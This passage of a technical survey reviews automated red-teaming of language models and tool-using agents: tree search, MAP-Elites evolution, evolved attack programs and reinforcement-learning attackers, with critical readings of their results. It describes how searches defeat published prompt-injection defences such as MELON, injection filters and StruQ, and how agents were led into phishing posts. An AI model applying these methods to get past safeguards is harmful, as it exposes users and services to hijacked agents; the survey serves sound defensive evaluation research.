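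PUCT doesn't have to try every branch. After 16 visits to the parent, with c = √2, an untried move with a prior of 0.1 scores 0.57, while one with a prior of 0.02 scores only 0.11. A move already tried, with a mean reward of 0.3, will keep outscoring the 0.02-prior move until the parent has had many more visits. This saves runs if the priors are good, but bad priors can keep the search from finding attacks.

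### Trees of conversations and trees of prompts

Huang and colleagues' attacker can start with innocent questions and become more specific, ask for arguments against a harmful act and then reverse them, split a request into parts, or play a role. It can also replace a sensitive word with a picture. They tested it on seven models with 60 harmful goals, and counted a goal as a success if the search found an unsafe conversation for it. The success rate ranged from 51.67% for GPT-5-mini to 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. No whole number of successes out of 60 gives the rates for GPT-4o (98.21%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.77%), so those two models must have been tested on a slightly different number of goals.

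In the unsafe conversations that the attacker found, the average judge score rose until about the sixth turn and then fluctuated. Looking ahead should help when the score climbs over several turns like this. *DAMON*, another attack on chat models, also treats each turn as a move in a game tree.

Other systems build trees of prompts, where each node is a complete attack and its children are rewritten versions of it. The reward is available as soon as the target replies, so there are no later moves to simulate.

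*RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to attack chat models. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, reasons about the prompt at the selected node and writes several disguised variants. The program sends each variant to the target several times. The reward is the share of replies that Garak, an open-source testing framework, flags as successful attacks, so a prompt that worked once by luck gets a low reward.

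RedHit also trains the attacker between rounds, after every five iterations. It pairs high-scoring prompts from the tree with low-scoring ones and uses direct preference optimisation to train the attacker to prefer the better prompt in each pair. After 100 rounds, the attacker's prompts beat Garak's own on four of five small open models, by 1.65 to 20.7 percentage points. On the fifth, Gemma 3, they did 12.2 points worse, and Sorkhpour and colleagues suggest that simpler prompts work better on that model.

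*Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of style instructions, such as "concise" and "ambiguous", as the moves in its search. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow these instructions while keeping its outputs varied. They call it a world model, a term that normally means a model that predicts how its environment will respond, but theirs writes the new prompts at the expansion step. A judge then rates how well the prompts work.

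The method succeeded on 90.0% of harmful requests against Vicuna-7B, with an average of 14.1 queries, while TAP succeeded on 67.5% with an average of 16.8. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the method succeeded on 45.1% and TAP on 45.6%.

### AgentVigil

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents through the data they read. Its approach comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Each node is an injection template with blanks for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the program can use one template on many test cases.

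Wang and colleagues collected the starting templates from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. In each iteration, the program selects one or two templates, and a small language model shortens, expands, rephrases or combines them, or writes something similar. The program then runs the agent with each new template on a sample of cases and scores the template:

template score = (successes + C · new successes) / cases tested

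A success is new if no earlier template had solved that case. With C = 1, a template that works in 8 of 40 cases, 4 of them new, scores 0.30, while one that works in 10 cases, none of them new, scores 0.25. The attacker learns only whether each attack succeeded, and the bonus for new successes partly makes up for this lack of partial credit.

AgentVigil selects templates with UCB1, the formula that UCT applies at each node of a tree. UCB1 was designed for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. AgentVigil applies it to all the templates at once instead of working down from the root. Wang and colleagues chose this approach because testing a template is too resource-intensive for a deep tree.

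After testing a new template, the program adds a visit to each of its ancestors but does not change their scores. A template therefore gets no credit when its descendants succeed, although backpropagation would normally provide it. The tree mostly records where each template came from, and the search is closer to fuzzing with a bandit rule than to the four-step Monte Carlo tree search method.

Wang and colleagues ran the search against o3-mini on AgentDojo and against GPT-4o on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. They then tested the five highest-scoring templates from each search on held-out cases, including cases with other models, and counted a case as a success if any of the five worked.

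| Benchmark | Model behind the agent | Benchmark's handwritten attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (used in the search) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The templates carried over well to new tasks on the same model but unevenly to other models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they did worse than the handwritten attacks on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simpler injections.

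Defences also changed how AgentVigil ranked against handwritten attacks. On the cases used in the search, a detector that screens for injections cut AgentVigil's success rate against o3-mini from 71% to 25%, still above the handwritten attacks' 13%. Repeating the user's instructions after every tool call cut AgentVigil's rate to 12%, below the handwritten attacks' 21%. AgentVigil had not run its search against either defence, so its templates were not adapted to them.

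### A tree of attack components

*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) divides an injection into three choices, each with its own level in the tree: the step of the agent's run at which the injected text appears, the general method of attack, and the exact wording. Each attack is complete before the agent starts. Backpropagation works as usual, so a success with one wording also raises the value of its method and position.

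The search looks for attacks that take effect late. Yang and colleagues first rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the agent would perform several ordinary steps before the harmful one. Against Meta SecAlign, this alone raised the success rate from 6.2% to 20.8%. They therefore replaced the mean reward in the UCT rule with the branch's success rate multiplied by its average delay, measured as a fraction of the run's length.

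For example, a branch that succeeds 60% of the time with a delay of 0.2 scores 0.12 before the exploration bonus, while one that succeeds 30% of the time with a delay of 0.5 scores 0.15. An attack that takes effect immediately scores zero, however reliable it is. This scoring suits a search for hidden weaknesses, but it would make the search a poor way to measure an agent's overall risk.

### MIRROR

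*MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that look up documents or other sources before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). In the search tree, each node is a draft attack, and each move changes the draft, for example by rewording it, encoding the text, adopting a persona or splitting the request over several turns.

MIRROR gives the search a memory of about 36,000 successful attacks, each labelled with the tactics it used. For a new case, it retrieves the five most similar attacks and gives higher priors in the PUCT rule to moves that match their tactics.

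An attacker with a memory like this may copy from it. PAIR, TAP and a third method that started from stored attacks produced exact duplicates 73% to 84% of the time when attacking through poisoned text. MIRROR therefore has a novelty gate, which rejects any draft that matches a stored attack or one it has already accepted. The comparison ignores capitalization, spacing and punctuation, but it does not catch paraphrases.

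To save queries, the program simulates the target with a cheaper model, running up to 24 simulations per case. It can query the real target at most eight times, or five for attacks through images. An attack counts as successful only if it works again when the program replays it on the target.

Singh and colleagues tested four ways of attacking a general-purpose assistant. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

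| Attack | Cases | MIRROR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in retrieved documents | 100 | 47% | 79% (search for a suffix) |
| Instructions inside an image | 25 | 76% | 52% (text laid over the image) |
| Direct request by the user | 100 | 31% | 24% (new prompts without search) |
| Manipulation of the choice of tool | 100 | 97% | 86% (attack built for this purpose) |

MIRROR was the only method that covered all four, but its lead on direct requests was seven cases out of 100, which could be chance. With poisoned text, writing new prompts without search reached 63%, compared with MIRROR's 47%. Neither method copied stored attacks. Removing duplicates lowers PAIR from 77% to 7% and TAP from 72% to 6%, so MIRROR's advantage over those two is in finding new attacks.

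The poisoned-text test also differs from an ordinary indirect injection because the planted passage stays fixed and the attacker rewrites the user's question, which an outsider couldn't do. In the tool test, the program checks which tool the agent chooses but doesn't run that tool.

On a second target, an assistant that sorts security alerts, the other methods did better than MIRROR, though the comparison had only 9 to 28 cases. Singh and colleagues attribute the result to stored attacks that didn't fit the target and to the simulator's limits.

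### Separating the tree from its starting prompts

More than half of AgentVigil's gain over handwritten attacks came from the templates its search started with. On the AgentDojo cases used in the search, the handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of cases, Wang and colleagues' starting templates in 63%, and the full search in 71%. The templates therefore account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained. On VWA-adv, the three figures were 36%, 54% and 70%, so the templates account for 18 of 34 points.

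Even the remaining gain may come partly from trying more templates rather than from good selection. The 70% on VWA-adv appears to be a running total of the cases solved by any template, since the five best templates together solved only 60%. Such a total can't fall as templates are added, and the search added 100 of them.

Wang and colleagues tested a version that picked templates at random, and it improved markedly more slowly. But random selection ignores both the template scores and the exploration bonus, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A version that always picked the highest-scoring template would have shown whether the bonus helps. When they replaced their starting templates with AgentDojo's handwritten ones and kept the search, progress stopped after about four iterations.

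RedHit provides the most direct evidence that tree search helps. Removing the tree search lowered the success rate from 85.2% to 73.9% against Llama 3 and from 82.3% to 69.2% against a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Removing the preference training lowered it by almost as much, about 10 to 11 points. Sorkhpour and colleagues don't report how many queries each version made, so some of the 11 to 13 point gain from tree search may come from extra attempts.

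Chen and colleagues report a far larger effect. Removing tree search cut their attack's success rate against Vicuna-7B from 90.0% to zero. But sending the harmful requests unchanged succeeded 20.0% of the time against the same model. Without tree search, the attack did worse than using no attack method, which means it was broken, so the comparison can't show how much tree search adds to a working attack.

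Yang and colleagues compared their search with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which tests whether new attacks are useful but not whether tree search is a good way to find them. They also tested the selection score by removing delay from it. With the target held fixed, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% during the search with the full score, but levelled off near 51.0% when the score ignored delay. Rewarding delay thus produced more successes than rewarding success alone, perhaps because it led the search to a kind of attack that the target had not learned to resist.

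MIRROR is the hardest case to interpret because its memory comes from the same benchmark collection as its test cases, and Singh and colleagues leave to future work an experiment that removes one component at a time. Huang and colleagues measured what images contributed to their attacks, but they report no results for their attacker without the tree.

A fair test of the selection rule would vary only that rule and keep the starting prompts, the ways of changing them, the scorer and the query budget the same. Jao and Lampinen ran this kind of control for beam search by choosing the survivors at random, and it still achieved most of the gain. Monte Carlo tree search could also owe most of its gain to something other than its selection rule, and none of these experiments rules that out.

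### Costly runs, chance and resets

Go programs can run thousands of simulations because a simulated move takes a tiny fraction of a second. Running an agent requires many calls to a large model, so searches against agents use far fewer simulations. AgentVigil's search on AgentDojo produced 30 new templates in total. MIRROR's 24 simulations per case are too few to visit all 25 nodes on the second level of a tree with five branches at every node. With so few visits per branch, the averages in the UCT rule are based on very few results, and the priors and starting prompts matter more.

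A simulator that takes little compute allows more trials but adds its own errors. Singh and colleagues warn that attacks can succeed far more often against a simulator than against a different target model. Even when the simulator and the target are the same model, attacks often have a higher success rate during the search than in the final replay, because the model's replies vary.

Chance also makes the averages unreliable. In the example with branches A and B, the means differed by 0.15. If each run could only succeed or fail, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.23, so B could easily be the better branch. RedHit's repeated replies help, but six replies to a prompt that works half the time still leave a standard error of 0.20. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 replies per prompt.

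The mean reward may also be the wrong quantity to maximize. Suppose one branch has nine drafts that score 0 and one that scores 0.9, while another has ten drafts that all score 0.3. With equal visits, UCT selects the second branch, but a tester looking for the worst possible behaviour would want to explore the first. The search could pass the highest reward up the tree instead of the mean, but it would then favour branches with a single lucky result.

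Tree search also has to return to a node before expanding it. This is easy with a chat model, because the program can resend the earlier messages and continue from there. It is harder with an agent, which may already have sent an email, deleted a file or logged in to a website, because resending messages doesn't undo those actions. In a simulated environment such as AgentDojo, a tester could save a copy of the inbox and account balances at every node, but this usually isn't possible with a live website.

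Replaying the run from the beginning is an unreliable substitute. If the agent has a 90% chance of repeating each tool call, it repeats five in a row only 59% of the time. The other 41% of the time, the replay still uses compute but ends up elsewhere in the tree.

AgentVigil and *CoDeL* avoid the problem by making every node a complete attack, or part of one, and starting each run from a clean environment. This loses nothing for the outsider with the invitation, who makes no further moves once the assistant begins its work. But it also removes most of the reason for looking ahead, leaving a search over versions of a text.

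## Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts from complete attacks and needs no tree. It maintains a population of attacks and repeatedly makes new ones from old ones. Each attack's score is called its fitness. Selection uses fitness to determine which attacks stay in the population and which become parents. Mutation alters one parent, and crossover combines parts of two.

Engineers have long used evolutionary search to design things like antennas and circuits, where a mutation can be a small random change to a number. A random change to a sentence usually produces nonsense, so attackers use a language model to mutate text. The model reads a parent attack, often with its score and the target's response, and writes a new version. AgentVigil's rewriting of templates is this kind of mutation, and its UCB1 rule is a form of selection. Many evolutionary searches pick parents at random from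 the surviving attacks, without the visit counts that UCT needs.

### MAP-Elites

If an evolutionary search selects attacks only by fitness, variations of one early success can soon fill the population. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that search algorithms tend to settle on one or a few good solutions early and then stop improving. Their alternative, MAP-Elites, divides features chosen by the user into a grid and looks for the best solution in each cell. A search over robot designs, for example, could look for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight.

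The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate its candidate, or cross it with another.
3. Score the new candidate and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Put it there if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it. Then return to step 2.

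Suppose the tester of the office assistant sorts draft invitations by length and style. The judge gives a short reminder 3 out of 10 and several long policy notices between 5 and 7. A beam search with a narrow beam would drop the reminder. MAP-Elites keeps it as the best short reminder so far, and keeps only the best policy notice. If the mutator then rewrites that notice as a short reminder that scores 6, the new draft replaces the old reminder. Mouret and Clune cite this kind of borrowing between cells as a reason to search the whole grid at once.

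*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used MAP-Elites on chat models, with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The search was more successful when prompts could move between cells than when each cell evolved alone.

A grid guarantees variety only along the axes that the tester chose. Some evolutionary searches instead group similar prompts into "species" as they run. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on chat models, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations for each. The highest-scoring prompts became more alike in every version, and having more species did not reliably make them more varied.

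### T-MAP

*T-MAP*, from March 2026, uses MAP-Elites to search for attacks on agents that call tools. The attacks come in the user's own prompt, so it tests whether an agent will do harm for a malicious user, not whether an outsider can hijack the agent.

The grid pairs eight kinds of harm, such as leaking data or spreading misinformation, with eight attack styles, such as role play or a false claim of authority. The program first writes and runs one prompt for each of the 64 cells. For each later attempt, it chooses a parent from the cells whose prompt at least got the agent to call a tool, and it picks a cell to improve at random from the whole grid.

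In the cross-diagnosis step of *T-MAP*, an analyst model reads the parent's trajectory and identifies what helped, such as a persona that the agent accepted. It also reads the trajectory from the cell to improve and identifies what went wrong, such as a refusal or a failed tool call. The mutator then uses both findings to rewrite that cell's prompt, without receiving the parent's wording.

The mutator also receives a tool call graph, which records the number of successes and failures for each pair of consecutive tool calls, and the reasons for them. In Slack, for example, the strongest path was to list the channels, search the messages and then post a new one.

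After the agent has run on the new prompt, a judge gives the trajectory one of four grades, from refusal to completed harm. The new prompt replaces the cell's current prompt if its grade is higher. If the grades are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories and keeps the prompt that brought the agent closer to completing the harm, so the search can make progress within a grade.

The agents used tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. The five environments were a code executor, Slack, Gmail, the Playwright browser and a file system. The main target was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as mutator, analyst and judge. Each search made 300 attempts after the opening prompts. The model calls cost less than $5 in four environments and $13.67 in the file system.

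The main measure is the attack realisation rate, the share of the 64 cells whose best prompt led the agent to complete the harmful task. It averaged 57.8% in the main experiment. *T-MAP* also repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and the table gives the means.

| Method | Code | Slack | Gmail | Browser | Files | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repetition | 6.2% | 9.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 30.2% | 10.5% |
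| Refinement within each cell, using trajectories | 8.3% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 6.2% | 38.0% | 14.6% |
| Evolution across cells, without trajectories | 33.3% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 51.0% | 22.4% |
| T-MAP | 55.2% | 64.6% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 85.9% | 54.8% |

Results varied a lot between runs, so a single run can be misleading. Evolution without trajectories averaged 32.5% in the main experiment but only 22.4% over the three seeds.

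An attack counted as "realised" if the agent completed the requested steps, however little damage it did. In one Slack run, the agent posted a company-wide notice telling employees to reset their passwords through the attacker's link, which is a real phishing attack. But the judge gave the same top grade to a "denial-of-service attack" that sent 25 web requests in a row, too few to disrupt an ordinary website, and to a run in which the agent "stole" an invented user profile that it had itself put on the page. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on 96 runs, and were somewhat more willing to give the top grade. But they used the same grades, so their agreement does not show that the attacks were damaging.

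*T-MAP* also attacked nine models in the code environment, including frontier models of early 2026 such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It had a higher realisation rate on all nine than single-shot generation or evolution without trajectories. The Claude models refused relatively often, while GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were easier to attack. Prompts that succeeded on GPT-5.2 also worked against most of the other models. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of five runs completed the harm.

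### What trajectory feedback adds

The methods in the table differ in whether the attacker learns from trajectories and whether it learns from other cells. Compared with independent repetition, adding trajectories raised the average by only 4 percentage points, evolution across cells raised it by 12, and *T-MAP*, which does both, raised it by 44. An attacker that learns only from its failures in one cell may never find a working approach, while one that only copies successful prompts into other cells may lack information about why they fail there.

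Trajectories help mainly by producing prompts that the agent can carry through to the end, and less by reducing refusals. The agent refused the best prompt in 27.5% of cells under evolution without trajectories and in 11.0% under *T-MAP*. Where it didn't refuse, it completed the harm in 31% of cells without trajectories and 62% under *T-MAP*. Fewer refusals therefore account for about 5 of the 32 points between the two methods' overall completion rates, and the higher completion rate among accepted prompts accounts for the other 27. This makes sense, because a text reply can show that the agent agreed to a request, but the trajectory also shows that it then used the wrong file path or lacked a permission.

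The evolutionary baseline mutated the parent's prompt without any analysis of how the agent had responded, so the comparison doesn't quite test trajectory feedback against text feedback. Some of the 32 points could come from giving the mutator any diagnosis at all. A closer control, which the experiment lacked, would let the mutator read the agent's final reply but not its tool calls.

The ablations test the two kinds of feedback separately. Removing the tool call graph lowered the realisation rate from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised the share of cells that ended in tool errors from 11.0% to 20.1%. Removing cross-diagnosis lowered the realisation rate to 49.8% and raised refusals from 11.9% to 15.6%. The graph therefore seems to help mainly by steering the attacker towards tool calls that run. *T-MAP* describes these figures as averages over five environments, but the average numbers of distinct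 tool sequences, such as 23.88, cannot come from five whole-number counts. They are consistent with eight, so the ablations probably also cover the three combinations of environments described below.

The attacker model mattered at least as much as either component. In the code environment, the realisation rate was 56.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker, 32.8% with Qwen3.5-397B and 18.8% with Gemma 4 31B. The weaker models wrote poorer prompts and diagnoses, and the more safety-trained ones often refused to write attacks. Evolution without trajectories averaged 33.3% in the same environment with DeepSeek, so changing the attacker could lower the rate as much as removing all the trajectory feedback.

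### Whether the search finds longer tool chains

*T-MAP* presents its method as a way to find harm that emerges over several tool calls, but the successful attacks it prints use only one to five calls. The instructions to the mutator specify short, linear plans of one to four steps. These chains are far shorter than the ones OpenAI reports for its trained attacker.

The evidence for more complex attacks is a count of distinct tool sequences that led to completed harm. The average per environment rose from 12.8 under evolution without trajectories to 21.8 with them. But the realisation rate in the same experiment rose by a slightly larger factor, from 32.5% to 57.8%, so the extra sequences may only reflect the extra successes. The count also doesn't measure the length of the sequences, and it can rise when an agent retries a failed step, even if the attack is not a new kind.

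The combined environments provide better evidence. *T-MAP* gave the agent tools from two or three servers at once, such as Slack with the code executor, so it could read messages with one and process them with the other. Of the distinct tool sequences the search found, 46% used more than one server, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. The search can therefore find attacks that span multiple services, although the two printed examples have only four calls each.

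The tool call graph may itself favour short, familiar chains. It counts a step as a success if the tool call did what the agent intended, whether or not the step contributed to any harm. It also stores only pairs of calls, so it cannot record when a fifth call works only because of something the agent did in the first.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used evolutionary search to test whether published defences still work against an attacker who adapts to them. They chose 12 defences, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They considered evolutionary search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based attacks and human red teaming, and picked the attacks they expected to work best against each defence.

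Nasr and colleagues adapted their search from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs. The search divides past attacks among separate populations and stores the best in a MAP-Elites grid, sorted by length and by a measure of diversity. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of past attacks, some random and some from the grid, and writes eight new ones. Each past attack comes with the agent's output and a critic model's score from 1 to 10. They added the critic because a plain record of success or failure would have turned the search into random sampling.

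The search ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with at most 800 queries per case. The table compares it with AgentDojo's fixed "important instructions" attack. The figures are the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not it also completed the user's.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
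|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside data | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filters injections | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filters injections | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filters injections | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filters injections | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
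| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but with no defence in place the search succeeded in three quarters of the same cases. Some defences lowered that rate, but the search had only one run per case, and Nasr and colleagues report that results vary a lot from run to run. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

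On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent searches would use the remaining budget better than a single long search.

Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with a full one. The description helped because the mutator learned to write injections that told the agent to behave differently if it was only summarising a file.

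The results give less evidence on whether the MAP-Elites grid is useful. Nasr and colleagues also tried a plain evolutionary algorithm with a single population, and MAP-Elites did better in only a few settings. They doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm has much effect. They also noticed no completely new type of attack. The search used previously described methods, such as encodings, other languages and fake system logs.

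Reinforcement learning broke the defences on which they tried it:

- RPO, a protective system prompt tuned by gradients, failed against 98% of the attacks. A gradient attack did almost as well, at 96%.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed in every case.
- StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data, also failed in every case.
- Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a detector model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past it and switched the target to a different task, which the target then performed with over 80% accuracy.

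People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to their injections. The contest and the search had 29 combinations of case, model and defence in common. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each combination, while the search got one run. Individuals were closer to the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The experiment shows that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical red teamer does better than the search.

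Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence has failed if any adaptive attack breaks it, but that surviving every attack tested doesn't prove it is secure. They caution against ranking the 12 defences by these results, because the benchmarks and attack methods differed.

### Evolving the attacking program

The searches described so far evolve attacks inside a program that people designed, whereas *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves the program itself. Its experiments cover single-message jailbreaks of chat models, so they don't show how well the approach works against agents.

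In each generation, GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier attacking programs and their success rates, then writes three new programs in Python. Each program is tested on 16 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and GPT-5 corrects any errors. The best of the three is then tested on 50 requests and added to the archive. The programs can also consult a memory of failed prompts to avoid repeating them.

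The archive began with two programs written by people. The better one succeeded on 50% of requests against Llama-2-7B, and within six generations GPT-5 had written one that succeeded on 96%. Separate searches reached 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. The best existing methods in the comparison reached 88% and 83%. The best program against Llama-2-7B ran its own evolutionary search, which kept the strongest prompts, joined the first half of one to the second half of another, and added random extra instructions.

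Yuan and colleagues ran the programs on commercial models without adapting them. The Llama-2 program succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It used 94 queries per success against GPT-5.1 and 736 against Haiku 4.5. Across seven commercial models, the program evolved against Qwen3-8B averaged 49 queries per success and a 70% success rate, compared with 324 queries and 85% for the Llama-2 program. The success rates for rival methods come from another paper, so the comparison doesn't control for query budget. One rival, X-Teaming, had a higher success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 68% to 60%.

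### The risk of fitting the benchmark

The programs were evolved to maximise a benchmark score, but they don't seem to have overfitted to the benchmark's particular requests. Success rates also rose on HarmBench requests that Yuan and colleagues had held back, and the finished programs reached 100% on two other sets of harmful requests.

Overfitting to the judge is harder to rule out. The same HarmBench classifier is used to select the programs and to measure their success, and GPT-5's instructions list criteria very similar to the classifier's. A program can also query the classifier during an attack and stop at the first response the classifier accepts. Each query is another chance for a false positive, so even a low error rate per response can produce a false success.

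Five people rated 200 of the responses to check the classifier. It had counted 151 as successful jailbreaks, and a majority of the raters agreed on 138 of them. The other 13 were among the 52 responses that the raters considered failures. The classifier had therefore accepted a quarter of the failures, which is often enough for a search to exploit.

A second judge, StrongREJECT, rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The evolved programs averaged 0.58 against Llama-2-7B, 0.59 against Llama-3-8B and 0.85 against Qwen3-8B. The best other methods scored 0.12 and 0.23 on the two Llama models, so the evolved programs keep their lead under this judge. However, a HarmBench success rate of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the answers would be very useful to a criminal.

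The method also depends heavily on the starting programs and the model that people supply. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting programs, the search stopped improving after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5, the search improved only slightly on the starting programs. Writing one program per generation instead of three lowered the best result by 6 percentage points, or three requests out of 50, so selection among candidates seems to have mattered less.

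The programs also resembled one another. In the search against Llama-2-7B, all ten generations used attack templates with mutation and crossover, and eight told the target not to use typical refusal phrases. Yuan and colleagues attribute the similarity to GPT-5's training data, which includes published red-teaming research, and warn that it keeps the search from finding new kinds of attack.

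## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed target

Evolutionary search builds a collection of successful attacks but doesn't change the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights after each batch of attempts, making it more likely to write text like the attempts that scored well. The target stays fixed during this training, unlike in self-play, which trains the target too.

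### Searching afresh or training once

A search against the office assistant produces an invitation for one harmful action and one user request. To test a different action or request, the tester usually has to start the search again. A trained attacker, which researchers call a policy, can write an injection for a new case immediately because its weights hold what it learned from earlier cases.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning uses many queries during training but fewer per case afterward than tree search does. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared its trained attacker with the tree search method TAP on 1,700 cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B. TAP used an average of 48.3 queries per case, or about 82,000 in total. The trained attacker used 15,000 queries during training and then ten per case, or 32,000 in total. At those rates, the trained attacker uses fewer queries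 overall when there are more than about 390 cases. These totals exclude the compute needed to update the attacker's weights.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these attackers learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO has the attacker write several attacks for the same case and compares each with the group's average. Each attack gets a score called its advantage:

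advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the attacker writes eight drafts of the invitation, and one of them gets the assistant to send the greeting. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The successful draft has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each failed draft has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful draft and lowers, less strongly, the probability of the tokens in each failed draft.

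| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight drafts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Standard GRPO also limits how fast the attacker can change. Clipping removes the incentive to move an attack's probability more than a set amount, often 20%, in one update. A separate Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the attacker drifts from its starting model.

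### Why strong targets are hard to learn from

An attacker that succeeds 10% of the time will have at least one success in 57% of its groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups contain a success, and at 0.1%, only 0.8% do. Each of the other groups uses eight runs of the target and gives no useful feedback. This sparse reward problem is worst against the targets that a tester most needs to examine.

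In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained attackers with plain GRPO. Success reached about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences. Someone training a model on mathematics can start with easier problems, but in red teaming, as Yin and colleagues point out, the target and its defences largely set the difficulty.

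They also report that when a few attacks do succeed, the attacker copies their wording, its drafts become more alike, and it stops trying anything else before it has found an attack that works broadly. They call this entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

### Adding an easy target

Wen and colleagues' method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker against an easy target and a hard one at the same time. Training on the easy target first and the hard one afterwards didn't work. Midway through training on the easy target, the attacker occasionally found tricks that also worked on the hard one, but it then specialised in the easy target and earned almost no reward when training moved to the hard one.

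RL-Hammer gives an injection full reward if it beats both an easy target and a hard one, and partial reward if it beats only one of them. Suppose that two of eight injections beat the easy target and none beats the hard one. If the partial reward is 0.5, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. With the hard target alone, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two drafts with partial credit in a group like this one get the same advantage as two full successes would. Early training therefore teaches the attacker mainly to beat the easy target, in the hope that some of what it learns will also work on the hard one.

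RL-Hammer also removes the KL penalty, because an attacker doesn't need to preserve its general abilities and even a small penalty made its attacks noticeably worse. It rewards the attacker only if the injection is between set markers. Without this rule, the attacker sometimes wrote extremely long, repetitive text. Rewarding correct formatting by itself backfired, because the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack.

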